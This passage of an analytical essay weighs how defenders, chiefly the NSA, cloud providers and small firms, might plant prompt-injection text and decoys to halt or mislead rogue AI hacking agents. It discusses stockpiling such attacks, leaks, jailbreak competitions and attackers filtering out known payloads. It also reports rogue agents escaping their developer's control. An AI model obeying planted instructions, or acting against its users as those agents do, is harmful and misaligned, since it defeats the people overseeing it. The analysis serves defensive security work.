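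Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. This is closer to real intrusions than a die roll because a few are far worse than the rest. Let stealth be 10 per cent, persistence 80 per cent and *δ* 0.9. A payload that works on every intruder is worth 11.5. If the defender could save it for stakes of 16 or more, it would be worth 16.3, so a defender who can't control the timing loses nearly 30 per cent of the value.

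Careful placement can recover part of this. A defender can put published or easily replaced text near the edge of its network and keep its best secret attacks for places that only a serious intruder reaches. It can also hold a payload back until there is an alert, as Mantis did by sending its instruction only after a break-in. Waiting for an alert restores the defender's control over timing, but the payload then no longer works on undetected intruders.

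Text that halts an agent probably has lower stealth than text that misleads it, because operators are more likely to notice a halt. If so, defenders would do better under the model to use misleading text freely and save halting text for the most valuable places. Any payload should have higher stealth against a rogue agent that has no operator, unless the agent's copies warn each other.

These are rough guides, because someone has to estimate the inputs. Paulson and Griffin proposed a different model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because some of the quantities in Axelrod and Iliev's model are difficult to measure. Measurement is even harder for payloads, because the experiments described earlier mostly tested whether a text works on an agent and did not track the same text for months to see how long it kept working.

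### How fast a stockpile shrinks

Suppose a defender has 20 working attacks, and a constant fraction of them stops working each year. If the half-life, the time in which half of them stop working, is *h* years, the defender will have 20 × 0.5^(*t*/*h*) left after *t* years, and will need about 20 × 0.69 / *h* new attacks a year to keep the stock at 20.

| Half-life | Left after one year without replacements | New attacks a year to stay at 20 |
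|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 | 28 |
| One year | 10 | 14 |
| Five years | 17 | 3 |

If attacks have a half-life of six months, the defender has to make 28 a year to keep 20 working. Only 15 of the original 20 fail in that year, but many of the replacements fail too.

The software studies cover almost this whole range. If exploits fail at a constant rate, RAND's average life of 6.9 years implies a half-life of 4.8 years, and Brown's estimate of about one year implies roughly eight months. The same agency could need three new attacks a year or more than 20, depending on which figure is right.

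A stockpile of attacks can be expensive to maintain if each one works only for a short time. Tierney and his co-authors used a simulation to estimate that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost the US Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million. With the shortest lifetimes and the most complex weapons, the cost rose to about $625 million, partly because the programme had to develop twice as many weapons. They based their costs on the prices a broker offered for software exploits, so their estimates are a poor guide to the cost of planted text, which may be far cheaper.

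If new attacks are easy to write, their short half-life matters less. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained can write new injections whenever someone runs it, and could easily produce 28 a year. The hard part is testing them on the right models. A defender who can do this regularly has less need of a large stockpile, so the ability to refill it may be worth more than the stockpile itself. Without regular testing, a defender will soon be left with attacks that no longer work.

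The steady rate is also a simplification. Attacks on AI models probably fail in batches, when a developer releases a new model that resists many similar attacks. Twenty attacks on one model could all be useless within a week of its replacement, while twenty spread over several developers' models would stop working more gradually.

### Which half-life fits AI models

The evidence suggests that secret attacks lose much of their effectiveness within months against models that developers keep updating. Attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeeded nearly two-thirds less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the two models less than a year apart, so a steady decline at that pace would mean a half-life of no more than about eight months. Some competitors may have tailored their attacks to the older model, which would exaggerate the drop.

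The fall between two versions of Meta's Muse Spark was smaller, with the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained keeping about three-quarters of its success rate. OpenAI reported a much larger fall for fake reasoning, but it had trained the newer model on GPT-Red's attacks. That result is about what Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, because it shows what happens once a developer has seen an attack, and an attack that stays secret should last longer.

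If a rogue agent runs on copied weights, its developer can't send it an update, so the model keeps the weaknesses it had on the day it was copied. Ablon and Bogart call a software flaw "immortal" when it will stay in a product forever because the maker no longer maintains the code. A weakness in copied weights is immortal in the same way for as long as the agent uses that copy. So is a weakness in an open-weight model that an attacker downloaded and never replaced.

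The agent can still protect itself without changing its weights, by adding a filter, paraphrasing what it reads, or passing risky files to a second model. If it has enough computing power, it could train itself further, or it could switch to a newer open-weight model, which it may have to do anyway to keep up with improving defences. Any of these could make a stored attack useless in a day. But the agent needs a reason to act, and a filter aimed at known attacks won't necessarily catch one that has never appeared in public.

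So a single half-life can't describe the stockpile. The half-life seems closer to six months than five years against the newest commercial models, but an attack on a frozen copy might work for as long as the copy remains in use, which could be years. A defender should label each attack with the models it works on and keep the old attacks, since storing text costs almost nothing and a text that fails on this year's models may work on an agent that copied last year's. The defender still has to find out which copy it faces, or plant texts for several.

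### Leaks and shared flaws

The strongest evidence against hoarding is the leak of NSA hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers in 2016 and 2017. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the exploit, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. NotPetya, an attack that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, also used EternalBlue in June.

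FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) described how these leaks, and others published by WikiLeaks, drew attention to stockpiling by US agencies. The leaks also gave a rare glimpse of how often others find the flaws the NSA keeps secret. According to Herr and his co-authors, others had already discovered and fixed one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against relying on this 20 per cent rate because nobody outside the NSA knows how large the full stockpile was.

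A stockpile of payloads would be harder to guard than the NSA's tools. An exploit can stay on an agency's own machines until someone uses it, but a payload has to sit in a file or database where an intruder will read it. An agent that resists the text can copy it out of the network. Staff and contractors with access to that part of the network can also read every planted copy.

The harm from a leak would depend on the payload. If a text persuades many agents to run a stranger's commands, criminals could put it in emails and web pages that other people's agents read. They could use a text that halts agents for blackmail, or to disable a company's AI security tools before an attack. A false report about one agency's decoys would be nearly useless to anyone else.

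The speed of repair also matters. A company that serves its model from its own computers can protect all its customers by adding a filter once, which is faster than waiting for millions of Windows users to install an update. Open-weight models are harder to fix than Windows, because the developer can release a new version but can't change the copies people already run.

Even without a leak, somebody else may find the same weakness, and the risk grows with the size of the stockpile. If outsiders independently find 5.7 per cent of flaws a year, as in the RAND study, they have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of an owner's 20 secret flaws within a year. With Herr and his co-authors' figure of 12.7 per cent, treated as a yearly rate, the chance is 93 per cent. Meanwhile, the owner knows that everyone who uses the affected models remains exposed.

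Universal attacks make the conflict worse. Such an attack works on many models, which makes it valuable to a defender who doesn't know which one the agent uses. But it also means that the models used by banks, hospitals and the defender's own government have the same weakness.

### Who decides what to keep

The United States makes this kind of decision about software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about flaws the government has discovered or keep them for intelligence and law enforcement. They weigh a flaw's usefulness against the danger to the public, and an important part of that danger is the chance that someone else will find the flaw. The current rules, which the White House published in 2017, favour disclosure in most cases. The NSA provides the secretariat for the process.

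It's unclear whether the VEP covers weaknesses in AI models. Its charter broadly defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and a model that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions seems to fit. But the charter excludes some cases, such as the misuse of a product's existing features. An agency could argue that language models are meant to follow written instructions, and that planted text misuses this ability. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a similar process in 2018, which probably raises the same question.

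Ordinary software flaws already strain the VEP. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under Barack Obama, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change to handle the coming wave of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Attacks on AI models would add to that wave, since an automated attacker can produce thousands of slightly different texts. Officials could hardly discuss each one, so they would need rules for whole families of attacks.

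A software maker can usually remove a flaw once someone discloses it. An AI developer who learns of one prompt injection can block that text, but the model will still confuse instructions with data, and a new wording may work. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red suggests that training on large numbers of attacks helps much more. An agency might therefore do the public a real service by reporting its attacks in bulk. Reporting a single one would do little good, and the agency would still risk losing the use of it.

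### The case for keeping some attacks

Ablon and Bogart give the general argument for keeping flaws secret. Secrecy does little harm if flaws are so rare that nobody else is likely to find them, and fixing one gives the public only modest protection if they are so common that another can always be found. Gray Swan's competition suggests that weaknesses in AI models are common. That supports keeping a few secret, but it also means each secret gives less of an advantage, because a determined opponent can find attacks of its own.

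The case for keeping a flaw secret is clearest when the flaw is in a model that the public doesn't use, such as one a hostile government has trained for its own hackers. Telling the developer would protect only the attacker. The case is weakest for a flaw in a popular commercial model, especially if the flaw lets an outsider take control of an agent.

A defender may be able to disclose an attack privately and still use it against an agent running on copied weights. Suppose the NSA finds a text that diverts a popular American model and privately tells the developer, who trains the next version to resist it. The public gets a safer model, but an agent running on a stolen copy of the old weights remains vulnerable. A thief can usually install a fix for ordinary software, but would have to steal the retrained model to benefit from it. Private disclosure would therefore end the defender's advantage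 against future versions but leave its advantage against the old copy mostly intact.

This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer's fix reaches both attackers and the public, and people who keep running the old version stay exposed. It also depends on the developer keeping the attack text out of published test sets, where an operator could find it and write a filter. Dziemian and colleagues shared the competition's attacks with the companies concerned, so this kind of private reporting already happens.

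Some payloads are safer to keep than others. A text that only steers an intruder away from one network's real targets gives a thief little to use elsewhere, and may be stealthy enough to work many times. An instruction that makes any popular agent hand over its credentials is more dangerous to lose and more likely to attract thieves. An agency that wants a long-lived stockpile without another leak like EternalBlue therefore has good reason to fill it mainly with payloads that misdirect intruders on a single network.

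## Whether national security agencies have these advantages

Ee and colleagues suggest the NSA as a good candidate for using adversarial inputs against rogue agents, but they do not report that it has a programme to do so. Public evidence supports part of their case: the agency employs skilled hackers, runs a centre that studies weaknesses in AI systems and keeps its secrets on separate networks. The rest is inference, because nobody has shown publicly that the agency stores attacks on AI agents, or that a rogue agent in its networks would have to pass a few points where it would read planted text. An agency with such a stockpile would want to hide it, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to whether one exists.

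### Skills

The NSA announced an AI Security Center in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the idea came from an NSA study, which found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, described AI security as protecting these systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing".

Congress later wrote the centre into law. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires it to develop guidance on preventing or mitigating "counter-artificial intelligence techniques" (broadly, ways of manipulating an AI system or learning its secrets). The following year's act, summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), adds guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The agency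 now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explains that President Trump is trying to rebrand AI with that term.

These duties all concern protecting AI systems, whereas a defensive payload attacks one. The skills overlap, though, because testing whether a model resists prompt injection requires writing some injections. The centre promises on its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, to bring a "hacker mindset" to defence. It's reasonable to infer that some of its staff could write adversarial inputs, but not that anyone has asked them to write traps for intruders.

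The centre's publications are also mainly for organisations that run their own AI agents. In April 2026 the agency and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The announcement (NSA, 2026) lists five areas of risk, including agents with too many permissions and agents that deceive people or pursue the wrong goal. In May the centre released advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data.

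A document from October is more relevant because it deals with "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions with real-world effects that their user did not intend, which is nearly the same as going rogue. The NSA (2026) announcement describes ten practices for preparing for such incidents during testing and for recognising, containing and reporting them. It doesn't mention planting text for the agents to read.

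The NSA also seems to use AI for hacking. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to help it use Claude Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Nobody has confirmed whether the agency has used Mythos in live operations (Small Wars Journal, 2026, *Financial Times*). The agency may also have used the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to CPO Magazine.

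Although attacking networks with an AI model is different from attacking an AI model, the agency has an unusual opportunity to learn if the reports are right. Its staff can see in the logs what stops or misleads a very capable hacking agent. They could also run the agent in a replica of their own network, note which files it reads, and plant text in those files. That would let them estimate *r*, the chance that an agent reads a payload, and *w*, the chance that the payload then works, before any intruder arrived. The estimates would apply best to agents that use the same model.

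The clearest public evidence that the US government pays people to attack AI models comes from its research agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the GARD programme to protect machine-learning systems from deceptive inputs, and the researchers had to develop attacks to test their defences. Its newer SABER programme is setting up a red team to attack the US military's battlefield AI with techniques an enemy might use. IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence, has funded TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Another IARPA programme, ReSCIND, studies how defenders can exploit the mental biases of human hackers.

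Together these programmes cover most of the expertise needed, but none of them, as publicly described, uses planted text to stop a hostile AI agent. GARD and SABER also deal mostly with systems that interpret images and other sensor data, so their methods may not transfer well to language models.

### Staffing

The agency had cut about 2,000 staff by December 2025, according to Defense One (2025), which also reported low morale and gaps in the leadership. A Maryland state fact sheet had put the workforce at 39,000, so the cut was around 5 per cent. The agency is now hiring again, as Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) reported in November.

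Some of the recruiting targets the people Ee and colleagues have in mind. In July the NSA revived the name of its elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) traces to the early 1990s. The next month it invited potentially hundreds of former members to a reunion, partly to persuade some of them to return. *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026) reports that TAO breaks into foreign computer systems and often leaves behind software that collects data for months or years.

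Payloads do not seem to require a large staff, which would limit the effect of losing 2,000 people. Tracebit is a small company, and Yin and colleagues trained an effective attacker from a model with only about four billion parameters. A team of 20 would be about 0.05 per cent of the agency's remaining workforce, but finding 20 people with the right mix of skills could be harder than sparing them. A former CIA official wrote in The Cipher Brief that expertise in both cybersecurity and machine learning is rare, and that many organisations keep their AI developers apart from their security teams.

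The NSA's current reorganisation could create the same problem. It replaces the old directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that TAO will probably join the global intelligence centre. The AI specialists, network defenders and hackers would then have three different chiefs, although planting a good payload takes all three groups. Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security centre.

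An earlier reorganisation, begun in 2016, tried to bring the agency's attackers and defenders together, but many current and former officials consider it a failure. Nakasone thinks the new reorganisation is probably necessary, but he warned that its success depends on how well the agency carries it out and that many staff may soon retire (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). A former official expects the new centres to be fully operational by January 2027.

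### What is public about the networks

The NSA keeps its internal classified traffic on NSANet, a network separate from the internet. An NSA office also sets the security requirements for gateways between classified networks across the government, so the agency knows these gateways better than almost anyone and has some influence over their design. This supports what Ee and colleagues say about segregation.

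A network with strong outer boundaries may have few internal ones. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, took a huge number of classified documents from the National Security Agency. Officials later told the New York Times that he had used inexpensive, widely available software to crawl the agency's internal sites and copy what it found. The crawler did not have to get through a gateway for each document. It also didn't use a language model, so text planted to mislead one would not have affected it, although a canary might have raised an alert.

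The NSA promised to tighten its controls after the Snowden leaks, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that it still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. That was ten years ago, and the agency may have divided its networks much more finely since. Outsiders can't check, because a detailed map of the networks would be very useful to an intruder. The NSA's use of separate networks is well documented, but the claim that there are "natural chokepoints" inside them is an inference.

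On 17 November 2026 CNN reported that NSANet was down, citing six people familiar with the matter (Bertrand, Lillis and colleagues, *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say*, 2026). The outage lasted for hours, according to Al-Monitor's *NSA's secret communications system suffers hourslong outage* (2026). The NSA said it had experienced "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance, which affected some internal systems but left its most important capabilities working. It gave no further details of the cause (Tucker and Toropin, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026).

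Airlines, a bank and Apple had outages in the same week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said these disruptions were not a cyberattack and attributed them in general to organisations patching and upgrading old systems at the same time. The NSA has not publicly explained how routine maintenance took down its network.

The outage is weak evidence about chokepoints. If important systems kept working while NSANet was down, they presumably did not all depend on it. This could be because the network was divided or because it had plenty of backup routes. Backup routes can work against a defender who plants text, because an intruder may be able to use them to avoid the text.

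### Commercial models on classified systems

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the agreements as a step towards running the companies' models on classified systems, including top-secret ones. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but the agreements do not show which models, if any, run on NSANet.

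These models weaken one advantage of an isolated network. An intruder there normally has to bring its own model, which limits it mostly to open-weight or stolen ones. If a strong commercial model is already running inside, a small piece of malware could try to use that one instead. This would not be easy, because the malware would need access to the model and a way round the developer's guardrails, but it wouldn't have to bring in hundreds of gigabytes of weights or find the hardware to run them.

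A model on a classified system could also go rogue, and text placed at the gateways would not reach it. But the defenders would know which model it was and would control its harness and computing power, so switching it off would normally be better than trying to mislead it.

The agreements may help the agency more against outside agents that use the same models. A defender who tests attacks through a company's public service risks showing them to the company, which may train its next model to resist them. If staff can test on an isolated government copy, the company may never see the attacks. That would protect *d*, the chance that the other side has not yet learned to block an attack. This depends on what the contracts allow and what records the companies receive, neither of which is public. Permission to query a model doesn't include access to its weights.

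An agency that relies on a developer's engineers could lose them for political reasons unrelated to their work. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model during the legal dispute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September.

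### Authority to act

The NSA should find it easiest to plant text on its own networks. Part of its mission is to prevent and eradicate threats to national security systems, the government systems that handle classified, military and intelligence work, but other agencies run most of these systems. In 2022 a presidential memorandum gave the NSA's director, who oversees them, the power to issue binding orders about threats. Such an order might require other agencies to plant payloads, though nothing public suggests that a director has considered it.

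A payload can have effects outside the network that holds it. A false report that sends an agent to the wrong folder takes effect only within the defender's network, but an instruction can also make the agent run a command on its own machine. That machine may belong to a hospital that the agent broke into earlier, in which case the NSA would be changing the hospital's computer. The main American anti-hacking law exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity, so the NSA would need authorisation to rely on that exemption.

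The agencies are more used to acting abroad. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, and US Cyber Command carries out military operations in cyberspace. General Joshua Rudd heads both, so he can move an operation from one's powers to the other's. On private networks in the United States, the NSA generally needs the owner's cooperation. It already gives defence contractors free security help and could offer them payloads in the same way, but each contractor that accepted one would add to the risk of the text leaking.

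The government is also bringing in companies. *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that sets up a programme for approved private firms to conduct surveillance and disruptive cyber operations under federal control. The firms may target foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans and are not part of a foreign government. The memorandum does not rule out operations by AI agents. It might allow a firm to pursue a criminal gang's agent beyond the firm's own network, but a rogue agent with no foreign group behind it does not clearly fit the definition of a target.

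### Other candidates

A defender who wants to use adversarial inputs benefits from chokepoints, skilled staff, secrecy, legal authority and access to the attacking model's weights. The NSA is strong in several of these areas, but so are other organisations.

| Candidate | Weights | Chokepoints | Skills | Secrecy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Open-weight models; others not public | Gateways between classified networks | Hacking and AI security | Strong by design, with serious past leaks | Own networks, and wide powers abroad |
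| Frontier AI developers | Their own models | Their own model services and networks | Very strong on their own models | They usually fix the weaknesses they find | Own services and networks |
| Cloud providers | Models they build, and some they host | Interfaces that intruders in customers' accounts use | Strong | Weak if many customers receive the same text | Own systems; customers' data with consent |
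| AI security institutes | Some access by agreement | Few | Strong at attacking models | They report weaknesses to developers | Testing and advice |
| Other signals agencies | Varies by country | Similar to the NSA's | Similar, usually with fewer staff | Strong by design | National law |

Cloud providers may have the most overlooked defensive position. An agent that breaks into a company's cloud account has to request a list of files or passwords from the provider's software, as the agents in Tracebit's experiments did. The provider writes that software and could add a decoy to the replies in every account whose owner agreed. This would give ordinary companies a chokepoint without having to build one. But an attacker could open an account, list its contents and study the decoy, so the provider would have to vary the text for each customer. Providers can also close the account an agent runs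 on, which may be simpler.

The UK AI Security Institute has perhaps the best public record of attacking models. In December 2025 it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But its testers have the developers' cooperation, which a defender facing a stranger's agent would not have. The institute also has no large network to defend, and it tells developers what it finds so that they can fix it. A government could ask the institute to supply attacks to a signals agency, but developers might then be less willing to give the institute early access to their models.

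Britain's GCHQ and the Australian Signals Directorate combine spying and defence much as the NSA does. Sharing payloads among allies would spread the work of finding and testing them, but more people could leak them. Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work, which could give the country's agencies early access to its developers' unreleased models. If the NSA does send agents driven by Mythos into Chinese networks, the defenders there have as much reason to plant text as the NSA has in its own networks.

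### Whose model the agent runs

Developers look better placed than any agency when the rogue agent runs on their own model. They can use white-box methods because they have the exact weights, and they have records of the attacks that worked on the model in testing. OpenAI showed by building GPT-Red that it can also search for new attacks on a scale few others could match. If the agent uses the developer's own service, the developer hardly needs to plant text, because it can ban the account. Ee and colleagues note that Anthropic detected the September 2025 espionage campaign within about ten days and banned the accounts involved.

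A developer still has to notice an attack by its own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI had the weights, the harness and the network that its agents started from, but Hugging Face detected the attack first. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the runs without having to persuade the agents of anything. A developer's skill with adversarial inputs therefore matters most when an agent has completely escaped the developer's control, for example by running on a stolen copy of the weights.

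In that case the developer can write a good payload but can't easily deliver it, because the agent may be in somebody else's network. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer's text works on 80 per cent of the agents that read it, but only 10 per cent of agents ever do. The developer then stops 8 per cent of agents. Suppose also that the NSA can get 80 per cent of the agents on its networks to read a payload, but its own less thoroughly tested text works on only 20 per cent of those. The NSA then stops 16 per cent of the agents on its networks, or 64 per cent if it plants the developer's text instead. These figures assume that the other side has not learned to block the text.

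So the best defender against a stolen American model may be an agency and a developer working together. They already have channels for this, including the AI security centre's industry partnerships and the engineers reportedly at the NSA. If the weakness were disclosed privately, as described earlier, the developer could still fix it in later versions.

Agencies are more likely to have an advantage over commercial developers when no friendly developer made the model. A hostile government may train a private model for its own hackers, or modify an open-weight one so heavily that studying the original reveals little about it. The developer of a different commercial model could offer only attacks that might transfer, whereas an intelligence agency could try to obtain the private model itself. TAO routinely breaks into foreign systems and stays there, and in principle it could copy a model's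 weights, or at least its instructions and logs. The logs alone would show what had confused the agent before.

This use of espionage, which Ee and colleagues don't mention, may be the agency's most distinctive advantage, because a bank can divide its network and hire good researchers but can't lawfully steal a foreign government's model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, and weights may be too large to copy out of a well-guarded system unnoticed. The agency would also need to keep up with changes to the model. If it had that much access to the computers running a hostile agent, it might prefer to disable them or to keep watching in secret.

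## Whether less-resourced defenders are shut out

Ee and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs may be worthwhile only for defenders with a structural advantage, which seems to exclude most hospitals, water companies and small firms. Few of these organisations could develop their own attacks on AI models. But other people can write the adversarial text for them, and planting it is much easier than writing it.

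### Why they might gain little

Many organisations struggle with ordinary security. Ee and colleagues cite a 2024 Verizon report in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after about five days on average. A hospital can't easily close this gap, because installing a fix may mean taking medical systems out of service.

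Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call less-resourced defenders "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

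A business that can't manage these basics is unlikely to maintain a set of payloads, which requires tracking which models attackers use, replacing payloads that no longer work and checking that they don't disrupt its own AI tools. If its network is flat, it also has fewer good places to put them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that infrastructure operators often lack the in-house skills to build convincing decoys, although they control the parts of the network where decoy industrial equipment would have to go.

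Large companies can have the same problems. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. It fixed most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took two and a half months to notice the intrusion. Murphy and Stone blame a patching process that relied on employees to know which software was running where, a weakness that an internal audit had identified years earlier.

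The Equifax case also suggests why planted text might suit a badly run network. A decoy next to the customer records can catch an intruder who came in through any hole, including one the company doesn't know about and so can't close. The Equifax attackers were people, so text written to stop an AI agent would not have affected them, but a canary could still have raised an alert well before July.

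### Text that someone else has written

Tracebit has published its context bombs on GitHub, where anyone can copy them. It also offers a free edition of its decoy product and says customers can have decoys running in 30 minutes. Users don't need model weights, a test network or knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

Text that halts an agent is especially easy to share because it depends on the attacker's model and hardly at all on the defender's network. A dental practice and a bank can use the same passage. A false security report takes more work because it has to fit the network it describes. A language model could do much of that work cheaply, as one did for Roh and colleagues.

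Published text should work best against an attacker who uses a common commercial model with its guardrails on and hasn't filtered out the known passages. Some attackers do use such models. Tracebit cites a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said attackers were misusing its models through Claude Code. Murphy and Stone expect AI to let people with little technical knowledge launch attacks, and these people seem the least likely to host and modify their own model. They are also more likely to attack a small firm than an intelligence agency. Free payloads may therefore work better against the attackers small firms usually face than against those the NSA worries about.

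Halting text also suits a small organisation because it works without staff. A canary gives a few minutes' warning, which is useful to a bank with a round-the-clock security team but not to a clinic whose only IT worker is asleep. If the text stops the agent, the clinic has until morning to respond. In this respect the weaker defender gains more, contrary to what one would expect from Ee and colleagues' argument.

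But attackers can share their countermeasures too. An operator can download Tracebit's list and write a filter that removes every passage on it. If somebody adds the filter to a popular attack framework, even unskilled users will get it with the next update. This could cut *d*, the chance that the other side has not learned to block the payload, from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in a few days. Small changes to the wording might get past a simple filter, but someone would have to keep making them.

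Free text is also a poor defence against an agent that runs on a modified model without refusals, as Schneier warned. More broadly, Pasquini and colleagues say the success of their own method largely depends on whether the attacker can modify the model to avoid prompt injection. A capable rogue agent might make that change itself, or look up the published passages and learn to ignore them. Some rogue agents may start with weakened guardrails, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

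### What a cheap decoy has to achieve

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give rough costs for decoys, which are the obvious places to put a payload.

| Decoy | Set-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens (fake credentials and files) | $50 | $1,200 |
| Thinkst Canary (ready-made decoy servers and devices) | $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| Reworr and Volkov's honeypot for AI agents | $8,000 | $2,000 |
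| Self-built honeypot running a full operating system | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |

Canary tokens therefore cost about $1,250 in the first year. In the earlier example, a payload with a 1.5 per cent chance of stopping a $1 million intrusion was worth $15,000 each time an agent broke in. That covers the cost of the tokens if the company expects at least one such intrusion every 12 years. With a 10 per cent chance of success, one every 80 years would be enough.

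For a small firm that would lose only $100,000, a payload with a 1.5 per cent chance of working pays for itself only if an agent breaks in at least once every 14 months or so. Few firms would expect that, so Ee and colleagues' conclusion seems right for a small firm with a poor payload. If the chance were 10 per cent, one intrusion every eight years would be enough, which is plausible.

Nobody knows how often AI agents break into ordinary companies. By early 2026 Reworr and Volkov's honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts but only 14 possible AI agents, three of which met both of the researchers' tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues took this to mean that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force, though they noted that the honeypot captured only a small part of the world's attacks. The figures also predate the release of ARTEX and the Hugging Face breach.

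This calculation counts only the benefit of the text, but a decoy is useful without any. Grafana Labs, a software company, had placed canary tokens throughout its systems before an attacker exploited a flaw in one of its automated GitHub workflows. The attacker tested a stolen Amazon credential that was actually a canary, which alerted the company immediately. If a firm would buy the decoy anyway, the text only has to be worth the extra effort of pasting it in and keeping it up to date. However, the estimates may not cover all the staff time a firm would spend on false alarms and misfires.

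### Who should get the secret attacks

An agency that wants to help weaker defenders could give them better text than anything on GitHub. But each copy gives attackers another chance to learn about it, so the agency appears to have to choose between protecting others and protecting itself.

The agency may give up less by sharing a secret text than it seems. Suppose that each time an agent reads the text, there is a 5 per cent chance that its operator works out what happened and that everyone soon blocks the text. On average, agents will read it 20 times before the secret is out. If the text stops the agent in 80 per cent of readings, it will stop about 16 intrusions, whether the readings take place in one agency over ten years or in 1,000 hospitals over a month. In this simple model, sharing changes who benefits and how soon, but not how many intrusions the text can stop.

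Sharing can even increase the number of intrusions stopped if the text would soon stop working. Suppose the agency meets two suitable agents a year, and a new model makes the text useless after eight months. The text will probably stop about one intrusion if the agency keeps it secret, whereas hospitals could have used it to stop most of the other 15. An agency could therefore share the attacks that are likely to expire soon, such as those on commercial models that developers often update, and keep secret those that work on private models or old stolen weights.

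The model leaves out some reasons for secrecy. One intrusion into a military network could matter more than 15 into company networks. People can also leak a text that no agent has read, and giving it to 1,000 hospitals means trusting all their staff. But secrecy can also hurt weaker defenders, as it did after EternalBlue leaked. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses from WannaCry alone at more than $4 billion.

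### Sharing without publishing

A cloud provider could protect its customers without giving them the text. Amazon already does something similar with MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoy sensors that imitate its customers' systems. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Amazon automatically adds the information MadPot collects about an attacker to its customers' protections within 30 minutes. They estimate that MadPot costs $11 million to $30 million a year to run, which would be $11 to $30 per customer if a million customers shared the cost.

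MadPot collects intelligence and blocks known attackers, and nothing in its description suggests that it plants text for AI agents. But a provider that ran payloads the same way could replace one in every account as soon as it stopped working, which few small firms would do for themselves. The provider could not easily protect the old servers and industrial controllers that hospitals and utilities run on their own premises.

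A government service could cover some less-resourced defenders. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that intelligence and security agencies fund and coordinate honeypots for organisations that can't run their own, particularly in critical infrastructure. The service could keep its best prompt-injection text on a central server and send it to a decoy at, for example, a hospital only when something accessed the decoy, much as Mantis did on a single machine. Hospital staff would never hold a copy, and the service could choose text to suit the intruder's model.

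A central service would be an attractive target, though. An attacker who took it over could send their own text to every hospital using it, perhaps to disable the hospitals' AI tools. The decoys would also need a connection to the service, and operators keep some industrial systems offline for good reason. For these systems, an agency could supply text in advance and accept that some of it will leak.

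Companies that sell decoys may be able to reach small organisations soonest, because they already have products and customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that adapting existing honeypots to detect AI agents could be the fastest way to get this kind of detection into wide use. A vendor can give each customer slightly different text, but it can't keep the general method secret from an attacker who becomes a customer.

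### Where a blocked agent goes next

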